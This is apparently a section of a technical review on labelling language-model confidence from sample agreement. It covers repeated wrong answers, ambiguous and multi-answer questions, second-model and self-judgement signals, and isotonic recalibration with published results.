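The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, this probability is

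$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For the earlier planet question, with nine samples for Venus and one for Mars, $C$ is (9 × 8)/(10 × 9) = 0.8. When all the samples are wrong, $C$ equals the average leave-one-out agreement label, so an increase from 0.65 to 0.77 on such questions raises the labels on false answers by an average of 12 points.

| Test set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
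|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four-option science) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option exams) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The probability rose in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are too uncertain to mean much alone, so the evidence is the consistent increase across all ten. Reasoning also changed which problems the models got wrong, which could have distorted the comparison. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. The tenth, AMC at 32B, had too few, and it had shown the largest difference before this restriction.

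Reasoning also made errors less common, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. Trainers who sample with reasoning will therefore have fewer false answers in their data, but the remaining ones will have higher confidence labels. The effect on labels as a whole was small. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better with reasoning off, though not on every individual set. For the 8B model, the AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on, and on the other sets it was 0.869 and 0.805.

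These were post-trained models. In the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, reasoning scattered even the right answers and left the models underconfident.

### Known and suspected causes

Repeated errors come from stable preferences for particular wrong answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026) estimated these preferences from some runs of a question, simulated independent samples that followed them, and compared the result with a held-out run. For five open-weight models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences between runs could explain the rest. Drawing more samples under the same conditions therefore only gives a more precise estimate of the model's preference for the wrong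 answer.

The preference can also persist when the prompt changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) collected runs of GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond by several people using different prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for everyone who ran them. Some of these questions seemed ambiguous or had doubtful reference answers, so not all of the 28% are model errors.

One known cause of repeated wrong answers is a bias towards certain positions in a list of options. According to Althoubi's summary of the test, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 50% to 29% when the researchers reordered the options. High agreement on the letter C can therefore mean that the model tends to choose C regardless of which option it labels. Trainers can reduce this problem without knowing the correct answers by shuffling the options for each sample and counting agreement on the text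 of the option.

Models also repeat common human misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence signals on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to invite such misconceptions. Semantic entropy reached AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 on four models, and the models' own true/false judgements reached 0.44 to 0.64. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations for labelled answers reached 0.80 to 0.94. The models were small or old, including two versions of GPT-2, and the classifiers judged answers supplied by the dataset, which is easier than judging what a model writes freely.

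These experiments show that the errors are systematic, with option order contributing to some and others matching popular misconceptions. None traces a repeated error to the text or training step that produced it. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may be responsible, but leave both possibilities to be tested in controlled experiments. Zhang, Tang and colleagues leave open whether shared training bias explains the preferences they measured. The reasoning experiment shows that a model can repeat its errors more often without any change to its parameters, so training alone can't explain how concentrated they are.

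### Four kinds of scatter

A right answer can get a low label for reasons unrelated to doubt. In each of these invented cases, three of ten samples match the answer in the training example, so the label is 30%.

| Cause | The ten samples | Samples that are right | Does the label reflect doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is in the minority | Mercury 3, Venus 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Several answers are valid | Camel 3, scorpion 3, fennec fox 4 | 10 | No |
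| The question is ambiguous | Champions in basketball 3, in other sports 7 | 10, under different readings | Only about what the question means |
| The matching rule splits one meaning | Yorkshire 3, Selby, Yorkshire 7 | 10 | No |

The split in the last row is a clustering mistake, and a better matching rule removes it. The other three need different treatment.

### Right answers in the minority

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how often the right answer appears among a model's samples but loses the vote. Three open-weight reasoning models answered 150 competition-mathematics questions 16 times each. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the most common answer was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time.

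The chance that at least one sample is right grows quickly with the number of samples. A model that gives the right answer only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of giving it at least once in 16 samples, but a 5% label would still correctly describe how often the model is right. The gap between 78.4% and 87.7% therefore doesn't show that the model has knowledge missing from the labels.

Drawing more samples won't correct the majority vote when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the vote settles on whichever answer has the highest probability. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, a very large sample will almost certainly include the right answer, but the wrong one will almost certainly win the vote.

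The low label therefore correctly reflects the model's doubt, and trainers shouldn't raise it just because the answer was right. Raising the label for every right answer that only a minority of samples gave would teach the model to be confident in answers it rarely gives.

The label may be too low when the right answer has a small share but still leads. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer has a share of 37.5%, which wins if the other five all differ but loses if they are identical. Althoubi looked at problems where fewer than half the samples were right and found that the right answer still won the vote on 14.4% of them in non-reasoning models and 9.8% in reasoning models. Reasoning models would have the lower rate if reasoning makes errors more alike, although the difference could be due to chance. Recording the gap between the top two answers alongside the label would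 help trainers find such cases.

### Several valid answers

If a question has several valid answers, a model that has learned all of them can still have a low agreement rate. Ordinary training encourages this because, as *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) points out, each training example raises the probability of its own answer at the expense of other right answers. If two right answers appear equally often after a question in the training text, the loss is lowest when the model gives each one half the time.

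In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues tested the effect on 539 sets of related questions. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one that was too vague to answer. They tried 16 sources of confidence on five models, including GPT-4.1.

The score was the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards its least confident answers. It is 1 if the confidence puts every wrong answer below every right one and 0 if the order is random. These are averages over the five models:

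| Source of confidence | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every method did worse on questions with several valid answers, because right answers looked as uncertain as wrong ones. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with one valid answer, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the decline. The performance of stated confidence fell most on average, but it remained competitive with the other methods for GPT-4.1.

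When a question has several valid answers, asking for all of them at once can restore the link between agreement and knowledge. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, did this with 2,042 such questions and found that the consistency of a model's lists still predicted whether their contents were correct. A model that knows all the valid answers can list them every time, whereas a model that is guessing will produce a different list in each sample.

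Trainers could label single answers by sampling several lists. For example, they could sample ten lists of desert animals and set the confidence for "camel" to the share of lists that include it. This would distinguish a valid answer that the model rarely gives when asked for one animal from an answer that it rarely treats as valid. However, a model may also leave out an animal because it ended the list early. Yang and colleagues scored whole lists, so this use remains untested.

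The non-contradiction rule from Yona and colleagues would not work as a substitute. It would give "camel" and "scorpion" 100% each, but it would also give 100% to "penguin" if only one sample said it, because naming one animal doesn't contradict naming another.

### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can make a confidence label too low or too high. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" If a model names the basketball champions in some samples and the football champions in others, both answers get low labels, although the model may know both results. If it always names the basketball champions, the label is 100%, although the user may have meant another sport.

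In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, the models usually settled on one reading of an ambiguous question and almost never asked for clarification. Measures of uncertainty were lower on these questions than on ordinary questions that the models got wrong. So the sampled answers to an ambiguous question often agree, and the problem can't be detected from the samples.

Sampling several different models exposes more of these questions. *CLAIM* (2026) compared repeated samples from a single model with single samples from several models on three sets of user requests. On one set, 88% of the requests needed clarification, and the single model flagged 34% while the group flagged 73%. On the other two sets, the single model flagged too few requests and the group flagged too many. They flagged 54% and 78% on the set where 62% needed clarification, and 31% and 61% on the set where 50% did. These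 are only totals, so they don't show whether either approach flagged the right requests.

When the samples scatter, trainers can add the missing detail to the question and sample again. Yang and colleagues attribute this approach to earlier work on ambiguity. If agreement rises from 30% to 100% once the question names the sport, the answers varied because the question was ambiguous. If they still vary, the model probably lacks the fact. This test misses ambiguous questions that the model always reads the same way. That is especially true in systems like the one in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), which look for the source of uncertainty only after the samples have shown high entropy.

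A confidence score is a poor training target for an ambiguous question. If the model answers "Basketball champions, 30% confident", the user learns that the answer may be wrong, but it would be more useful to ask which sport the user meant. Trainers can rewrite such questions, leave them out, or replace the target with a request for clarification.

### Asking a second model

A second model can give a different answer when the first always repeats the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On the rest, Llama was right, wrong in another way or inconsistent.

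Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on 1,000 questions, with 900 of the answers right and 100 wrong. A second model repeats 10 of the errors and, because it makes some mistakes of its own, agrees with only 810 of the right answers. The two models then agree on 820 answers, of which 98.8% are right. They disagree on the other 180, which include 90 of the errors but also 90 right answers, so the sensible confidence label for this group is 50%, not zero.

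The outcome depends on how many errors the models share. If the second model repeated 60 of the 100 errors, accuracy in the agreed group would fall to 93%, and 69% of the disputed answers would be right.

Other studies suggest more overlap than 9.6%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a comparison of 349 models on harder questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

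The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues include only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% covers all of the first model's self-consistent errors. Multiple-choice questions also allow far fewer wrong answers than open questions do.

Still, the 9.6% figure may not hold for every pair. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 questions, counting each altered form separately, on which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent wrong answers. That is about 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the models failed independently. Some questions are hard for every model, which would raise this number even if the models shared no particular misconception.

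Different models often give the same wrong answer, which limits how much adding more models helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse even though, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

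A much stronger second model may make the first model's samples redundant. Ma and Zhang let a stronger model override a weaker model's vote when at least five of the stronger model's eight answers agreed on an alternative. This improved the weakest of their three models at some thresholds, but a vote among the stronger model's eight answers alone was more accurate than the combination at every threshold. For labelling, this suggests checking the trained model's answers against samples from the strongest model available.

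However, labels from a stronger model change what the trained model reports. If the weaker model always answers "Venus" and the stronger model usually answers "Mercury", a low confidence label on "Venus" is a better guide to the truth, but it doesn't describe how often the weaker model would repeat its answer.

For questions that a program can solve, running code is another source of evidence. Ma and Zhang had the same model write eight programs for each mathematics question and replaced the majority answer when at least six programs produced the same alternative. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Eight further samples of ordinary reasoning changed almost nothing, as we would expect if the model had a stable preference for the wrong answer. The method can still fail if the program misstates the problem, and it has no obvious use for factual questions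 such as where Henry I was born.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Trainers can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability the model gives to "True" as its confidence. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) used this signal in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* to train models to state their confidence more accurately without known answers.

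Models tend to affirm whatever answer they see, so Hedna and colleagues compare the answer with alternatives. For an open question, the model generates four other plausible answers $d_1, \dots, d_4$ and judges each of them. If $P(a)$ is the probability of "True" for the answer $a$, the adjusted confidence is

$$\frac{\exp(P(a)/\tau)}{\exp(P(a)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \exp(P(d_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly differences between the answers count. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for Venus, 0.7 for Mercury, 0.3 for Mars and 0.1 each for Jupiter and Saturn. With $\tau = 0.7$, Venus gets 0.36 and Mercury 0.27. The label on Venus falls a long way from the 90% that sampling gave it, but the model still prefers the wrong answer.

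The published formula also limits scores to a low maximum. With four alternatives and $\tau = 0.7$, an answer can't score above 0.51, even if the model is certain that it is true and all the others are false. Such scores may suit a small model that is often wrong, but they would make an accurate model underconfident.

On 2,000 questions from four datasets, the expected calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B was 0.161 for its unadjusted true/false judgement, 0.065 for the adjusted one and 0.170 for its stated confidence. Training on the adjusted judgement lowered the error of the stated confidence to 0.050. Across the four models in the study, the error fell by 56% to 78%. Hedna and colleagues chose these models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, because their adjusted judgement was already better calibrated than their stated confidence. Part of such a gain can come from making an overconfident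 model state lower numbers, as the random-label control by Jang and colleagues showed.

Self-judgement does worst on the errors that agreement also misses. For Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception will usually affirm it when asked. On the self-consistent errors of Tan and colleagues, self-judgement still scored above chance for every model and dataset, at 0.53 to 0.75. It could therefore help rank unanimous answers, which agreement alone leaves tied.

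Agreement between a model's judgements and its answers is also weak evidence that the answers are right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how models apply a concept when they generate text and when they evaluate it. In a medical test, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the analysis controlled for their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

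Other signals from the same model have a similar weakness. Althoubi weighted the votes of eight samples by each of six such signals, and by all six combined. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset significantly improved on a simple majority vote. Some signals changed direction. In Qwen3 8B, for example, a high probability on the answer token counted in favour of that answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. These results concern the choice of an answer, not the calibration of a label, but they are a reason to check each signal in the mode the finished model will use.

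If every sample agrees on "Venus" but the model's own check scores that answer 0.36, or another model rates "Mercury" higher, the confidence label should probably be lower than 100%. How much lower depends on how often such answers are right, which trainers can measure only on questions with known answers.

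## Correcting agreement labels with known answers

If trainers know the right answers to some questions, they can measure how often each level of agreement goes with a right answer. They group the questions by the modal answer's share of the samples, find the fraction of modal answers in each group that are right, and use that fraction as the label. If $Q_s$ is the set of questions whose modal answer has share $s$, and $z_i$ is 1 when the modal answer to question $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the recalibrated label is

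$$a(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|} \sum_{i \in Q_s} z_i.$$

"Yorkshire", with seven of ten samples, is then labeled with the accuracy of all the answers that had seven matching samples, which might be 55% instead of 70%. A model trained on such labels learns to state its chance of being right. It no longer reports how often its own samples agree, as advocates of raw labels want it to.

### Fitting the curve

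When a group contains few questions, its accuracy is a noisy estimate, and answers with 80% agreement can look less reliable than answers with 70%. Isotonic regression, which BASC applies to agreement, also removes such reversals in accuracy. It finds the labels $g(s)$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \bigl(z_i - g(s_i)\bigr)^2$$

on condition that $g$ never falls as $s$ rises. In this invented set of 300 questions, it merges the groups at 0.7 and 0.8 and gives both their overall accuracy:

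| Agreement | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Label after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Platt scaling, a common alternative, fits an S-shaped logistic curve with two adjustable numbers. *Pinocchio* (2026), which applies both methods to stated confidence, notes that isotonic regression assumes no particular shape and can therefore correct errors that an S-curve can't. Zollo and colleagues compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling, a one-number version of Platt scaling, and plain grouping into ten bins. They fitted all four to agreement, not to known answers. Isotonic regression did better than the other three on token probabilities. On a score learned from the model's activations, it did about as well as the two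 scaling methods and better than grouping.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), correction with isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. In the other two, the ECE was already below 0.02.

### One label for right and wrong answers

In the last row of the invented table, 100 questions have full agreement and 70 of the answers are right. Recalibration lowers every label from 100% to 70%, which matches the group's accuracy, so the group's calibration error falls from 0.30 to zero. But a user who sees "70% confident" on every answer still can't tell the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones. If all ten samples for the planet question had given Venus, that answer would be among the 30 and have the same label as the right answers.

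This group's Brier score falls from 0.30 to 0.21, the lowest that any single label can reach when 70% of the answers are right. AUROC within the group stays at 0.5. AUROC across groups also stays the same, because a correction that depends only on agreement can't place an answer with 80% agreement below one with 70%. Isotonic regression can still change it slightly by creating ties.

Separating the wrong answers from the right ones requires a second source of evidence, such as another model. Suppose the second model gives the same answer as the first on 60 of the 100 questions, and 54 of those answers are right, compared with 16 of the other 40. Labeling the first set 90% and the second 40% keeps the average at 70%, but lowers the Brier score to 0.15 and raises the AUROC within the group to 0.79. *Pinocchio* includes a simple method of this type, a logistic regression that predicts correctness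 from stated confidence and response length.

### Ten samples, two models, three datasets

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested recalibrated labels on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The study has also appeared as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They used GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. For each question, they sampled ten answers and found the most common one. GPT-4.1 grouped the trivia answers by meaning, and GPT-4o compared the most common answer with the reference answer.

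They then measured accuracy at each level of agreement, separately for each dataset. In their MMLU-Pro example, an answer that eight of ten samples share gets a label of about 0.35. They added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each label so that the model wouldn't memorize the few values that ten samples can produce. The training target was the modal answer followed by this score. They trained on 2,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA.

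The table shows the results for models trained and tested on different questions from the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 30% → 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 21% → 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 49% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 38% → 45% |
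| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 29% → 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 64% → 64% |

Calibration improved greatly in every case. Discrimination improved too, though hardly at all for Llama on trivia. Accuracy on grade-school arithmetic was very low, probably because the models had to reply with only an integer, which left no room to work through the problem, and because the researchers had removed many of the easier questions.

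For GPT-4.1-mini, the confidence that the trained model stated with a single answer separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as agreement among ten samples. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.71 on the MMLU-Pro test questions and 0.80 on GSM8K, compared with 0.68 and 0.76 for the trained model's stated confidence. On TriviaQA the trained model did better than agreement (0.83 against 0.79), although the two AUROCs were calculated on different answers.

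The random noise made no measurable difference to calibration or discrimination, but it did affect which numbers the model wrote. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values after training with noise and 12 without it.

### Raw labels against recalibrated ones

To find out what the answer key contributed, Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw labels:

| Dataset | ECE, untrained | ECE, raw labels | ECE, recalibrated labels | AUROC, raw labels | AUROC, recalibrated labels |
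|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Training on raw labels accounts for slightly more than half of the total fall in ECE on each dataset, and it needs no answer key. Recalibration accounts for the rest. The model trained on raw labels learnt to be overconfident from its labels, since agreement had an ECE of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.16 on the same three test sets.

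Recalibration had little effect on discrimination. AUROC changed by −0.01 on average (95% interval −0.03 to 0.01) across these three comparisons and three more in which the model trained on all the datasets together. This is expected from the argument about order, because within each dataset both kinds of label rank the questions in nearly the same way.

### The missing unanimous questions

Questions on which all ten samples agreed were by far the largest group, so Steyvers and colleagues removed many of them. They limited the gap in size between the most common level of agreement and the second most common to 20%. They did this to the test questions as well as the training questions, which made both sets much harder for GPT-4.1-mini:

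| Dataset | Accuracy of modal answers, all questions → test set | ECE of raw agreement, all questions → test set |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54% → 31% | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| GSM8K | 46% → 23% | 0.27 → 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 84% → 56% | 0.08 → 0.16 |

If the removed questions were chosen at random from the unanimous ones, removing them doesn't change the accuracy at each level of agreement or the recalibrated labels. The comparison between raw and recalibrated labels is also fair, since both models were tested on the same questions. But the sizes of the improvements apply to an unusually hard mix of questions. On the full trivia set, raw agreement had an ECE of only 0.08, so recalibration had far less to correct there than on the harder mix, where it reduced ECE from 0.23 to 0.08.

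The untrained model's error of 0.41 on trivia is also inflated. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 90%. Its most common answers were right 84% of the time on the full set, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on that set could be as small as six points. Llama's accuracy on its trivia questions changed less, from 88% to 72%.

Removing easy questions may also make the trained model underconfident in ordinary use. The model states its confidence without access to the ten samples, so it has to predict their agreement from the question and its own answer. When these give little indication of the agreement, its stated confidence will tend towards the average training label, which is lower without the easy questions. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test for this underconfidence on an ordinary mix of questions from the same datasets.

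A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the effect can be serious. They balanced the label values, so the average label was about 50%. Their Qwen3 model had trained on mathematics and answered about 95% of GSM8K questions correctly, but fine-tuning raised its ECE on GSM8K from 0.034 to 0.306. Reinforcement learning that rewarded calibrated confidence then lowered it to 0.028.

Keeping every unanimous question in the training set can also cause problems: Cacioli's model learnt to write 95% almost every time. A sensible compromise is to balance the training set across levels of agreement, test on the mix of questions that users will ask, and then correct any remaining gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

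### Uncertainty Distillation

Hager, Mueller and colleagues developed a similar method in *Uncertainty Distillation*, in which the model states its confidence in words instead of numbers. A workshop paper, *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, outlines the same procedure and reports preliminary results from a smaller model.

A program computes each answer's share of the 100 samples drawn per question. It then fits isotonic regression to every distinct answer, including minority answers, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used only the modal one. The program sorts the recalibrated shares into five bins of equal width, labeled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and adds the matching label to each answer. A recalibrated share of 0.7, for example, would get "high confidence". If several samples reached the answer by different reasoning, the program picks one at random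 for the training example.

Hager and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B on 20,000 questions each from MMLU and SocialIQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday social situations. They compared the trained models, which answer each test question once, with a method that samples 20 answers per question and clusters them by meaning. High-confidence accuracy covers only the answers in the top two bins.

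| Model and dataset | AUROC, trained | AUROC, 20 samples | High-confidence accuracy, trained | High-confidence accuracy, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 83.3% | 75.8% |

The trained models separated correct from incorrect answers better in all four cases, with a twentieth as many samples at the time of use. Part of this advantage may come from the evaluation. Hager and colleagues also sorted the clustering scores into five bins, which created ties that may have lowered the clustering method's AUROC. High-confidence accuracy is hard to compare without knowing how many answers each method put in the top two bins. Hager and colleagues don't report ECE, because phrases such as "high confidence" have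 no obvious numerical value.

Training also lowered accuracy compared with prompting the original models for an answer and a confidence. The drop was 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points in three cases and 8.1 points for Llama on MMLU, from 61.3% to 53.2%.

Wrong answers in the training data may contribute to such losses. Hager and colleagues measured the effect on two smaller models, using 15 question-answering tasks and 1,000 samples per question. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on these tasks, so they also built Instruct-T5, which had not.

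| Wrong answers allowed per question | Instruct-T5: AUROC | Instruct-T5: accuracy | FLAN-T5: AUROC | FLAN-T5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% | 0.868 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% | 0.876 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% | 0.873 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% | 0.883 | 61.1% |

For Instruct-T5, allowing two wrong answers per question raised AUROC by 0.028 but lowered accuracy by eight points, a drop that outweighs the gain for most uses. FLAN-T5's accuracy barely fell, possibly because the model had already learned the material. Hager and colleagues recommend including few wrong answers and allowed at most one per question in their main experiments. Trainers could avoid much of this trade-off by leaving the tokens of wrong answers out of the loss, as Wang and colleagues do.

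Instruct-T5 still discriminated fairly well when trained only on right answers, whereas removing wrong answers ruined Cacioli's first model. The labels likely explain the difference. Nearly all of Cacioli's remaining examples were labeled 95%, while agreement probably varied more among right answers to these 15 tasks.

### Why discrimination rose in one experiment

Recalibration improved discrimination in one setting, raising the AUROC of Llama trained on SocialIQA from 0.680 with raw labels to 0.784 with recalibrated ones. This seems to conflict with the unchanged AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini and with the rule that a rising curve can't reorder answers.

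The use of five phrases may explain this, though neither group of researchers tested it. Sorting labels into bins discards their order within each bin, and recalibration moves labels between bins. Suppose three groups of 100 answers have agreement of 0.85, 0.9 and 1.0. All 300 raw labels fall in the top bin, so every training example is labelled "very high confidence" and the labels have an AUROC of 0.5. If the groups' accuracies are 45%, 62% and 81%, recalibration gives them "medium", "high" and "very high" confidence. The AUROC of the labels rises to 0.67, although the program has learnt nothing about individual answers. Steyvers and colleagues trained on numbers, so their raw labels of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 were already distinct.

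Their removal of unanimous questions could also have contributed, because it gave the model varied labels in both versions of the experiment. *Uncertainty Distillation* describes no such step, so a single phrase may have dominated Llama's raw training data. A model trained mostly on examples with one phrase is less likely to learn when to use the others.

Results on smaller models fit this explanation. Instruct-T5 and a version of T5-base fine-tuned on reading comprehension were already well calibrated, so recalibration would have moved few answers between bins. It made almost no difference to their AUROC (0.751 with and without it for Instruct-T5, and 0.804 against 0.800 for T5-base).

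The rise for Llama could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single comparison between two training runs. At 0.104, it is larger than the 0.03 by which GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC moved in either direction on individual datasets, but the models and tasks were different. Training Llama on raw shares written as numbers, or on shares sorted into five bins with equal numbers of answers, would show whether the bins were responsible.

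### What the answer key costs

*Uncertainty Distillation* needed far more computation for sampling than for fine-tuning. Drawing 100 samples for each of 20,000 questions means generating two million responses, which took 350 hours on Nvidia A100 processors for SocialIQA. Fine-tuning took three hours on two A100s.

Trainers can fit a usable curve with a few hundred known answers if those answers cover the range of agreement. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points with 50 questions at a given level of agreement and 3.2 points with 200. Trainers can then apply the curve to similar questions without known answers. With 500 known answers and 20,000 questions without them, only 2.4% of the labels require a known answer. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Hager and colleagues divided their data this way, but the method allows it.

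Zollo and colleagues trained their two-stage predictor either on 400 known answers or on agreement between two samples. On mathematics, its average ECE was 0.038 with known answers and 0.046 with agreement. On question answering, the figures were 0.064 and 0.119. Known answers therefore helped more on question answering, where agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

The known answers and the grading also have to be right. If 95% of the answers at some level of agreement are right, but an automatic grader rejects 5% of right answers because of their wording, the measured accuracy will be about 90%. Using more questions won't remove this error. Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier check in which GPT-4o agreed with human graders on 97% of 336 trivia answers.

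The questions with known answers should be ones the model has not trained on. Otherwise it may give the same memorized, correct answer in every sample, which makes agreement look more reliable than it is on new questions. FLAN-T5 had seen the questions used to fit its curve, and recalibration lowered its AUROC slightly, from 0.883 to 0.873. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so trainers can rarely rule out that a model has seen an old public dataset, and newly written questions are safer.

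### New subjects

A curve fitted on one subject can be badly wrong on another. According to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were right only 52% of the time when agreement was at least 0.8. If trainers had fitted the curve on an easier subject where such answers were right 90% of the time, their labels for these GPQA answers would be 38 points too high.

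Combining subjects can hide this problem. Suppose unanimous answers are right 90% of the time in history and 50% of the time in chemistry. A single curve fitted on equal numbers of unanimous answers from each subject labels them all 70%. The ECE over the combined set is zero, but the labels are 20 points too low in history and 20 points too high in chemistry. Trainers should therefore fit a separate curve for each subject that has enough known answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did for each dataset.

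A fine-tuned model can adapt better than a fixed curve because it reads the question and might recognize a hard subject. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by training on all three datasets together and evaluating on three others. These were MetaMedQA, which has medical questions; LegalBench, which has legal ones; and a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, one true and one a common misconception.

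| Test set and model | AUROC | ECE | ECE with added comparison training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.05 |
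| LegalBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.03 |

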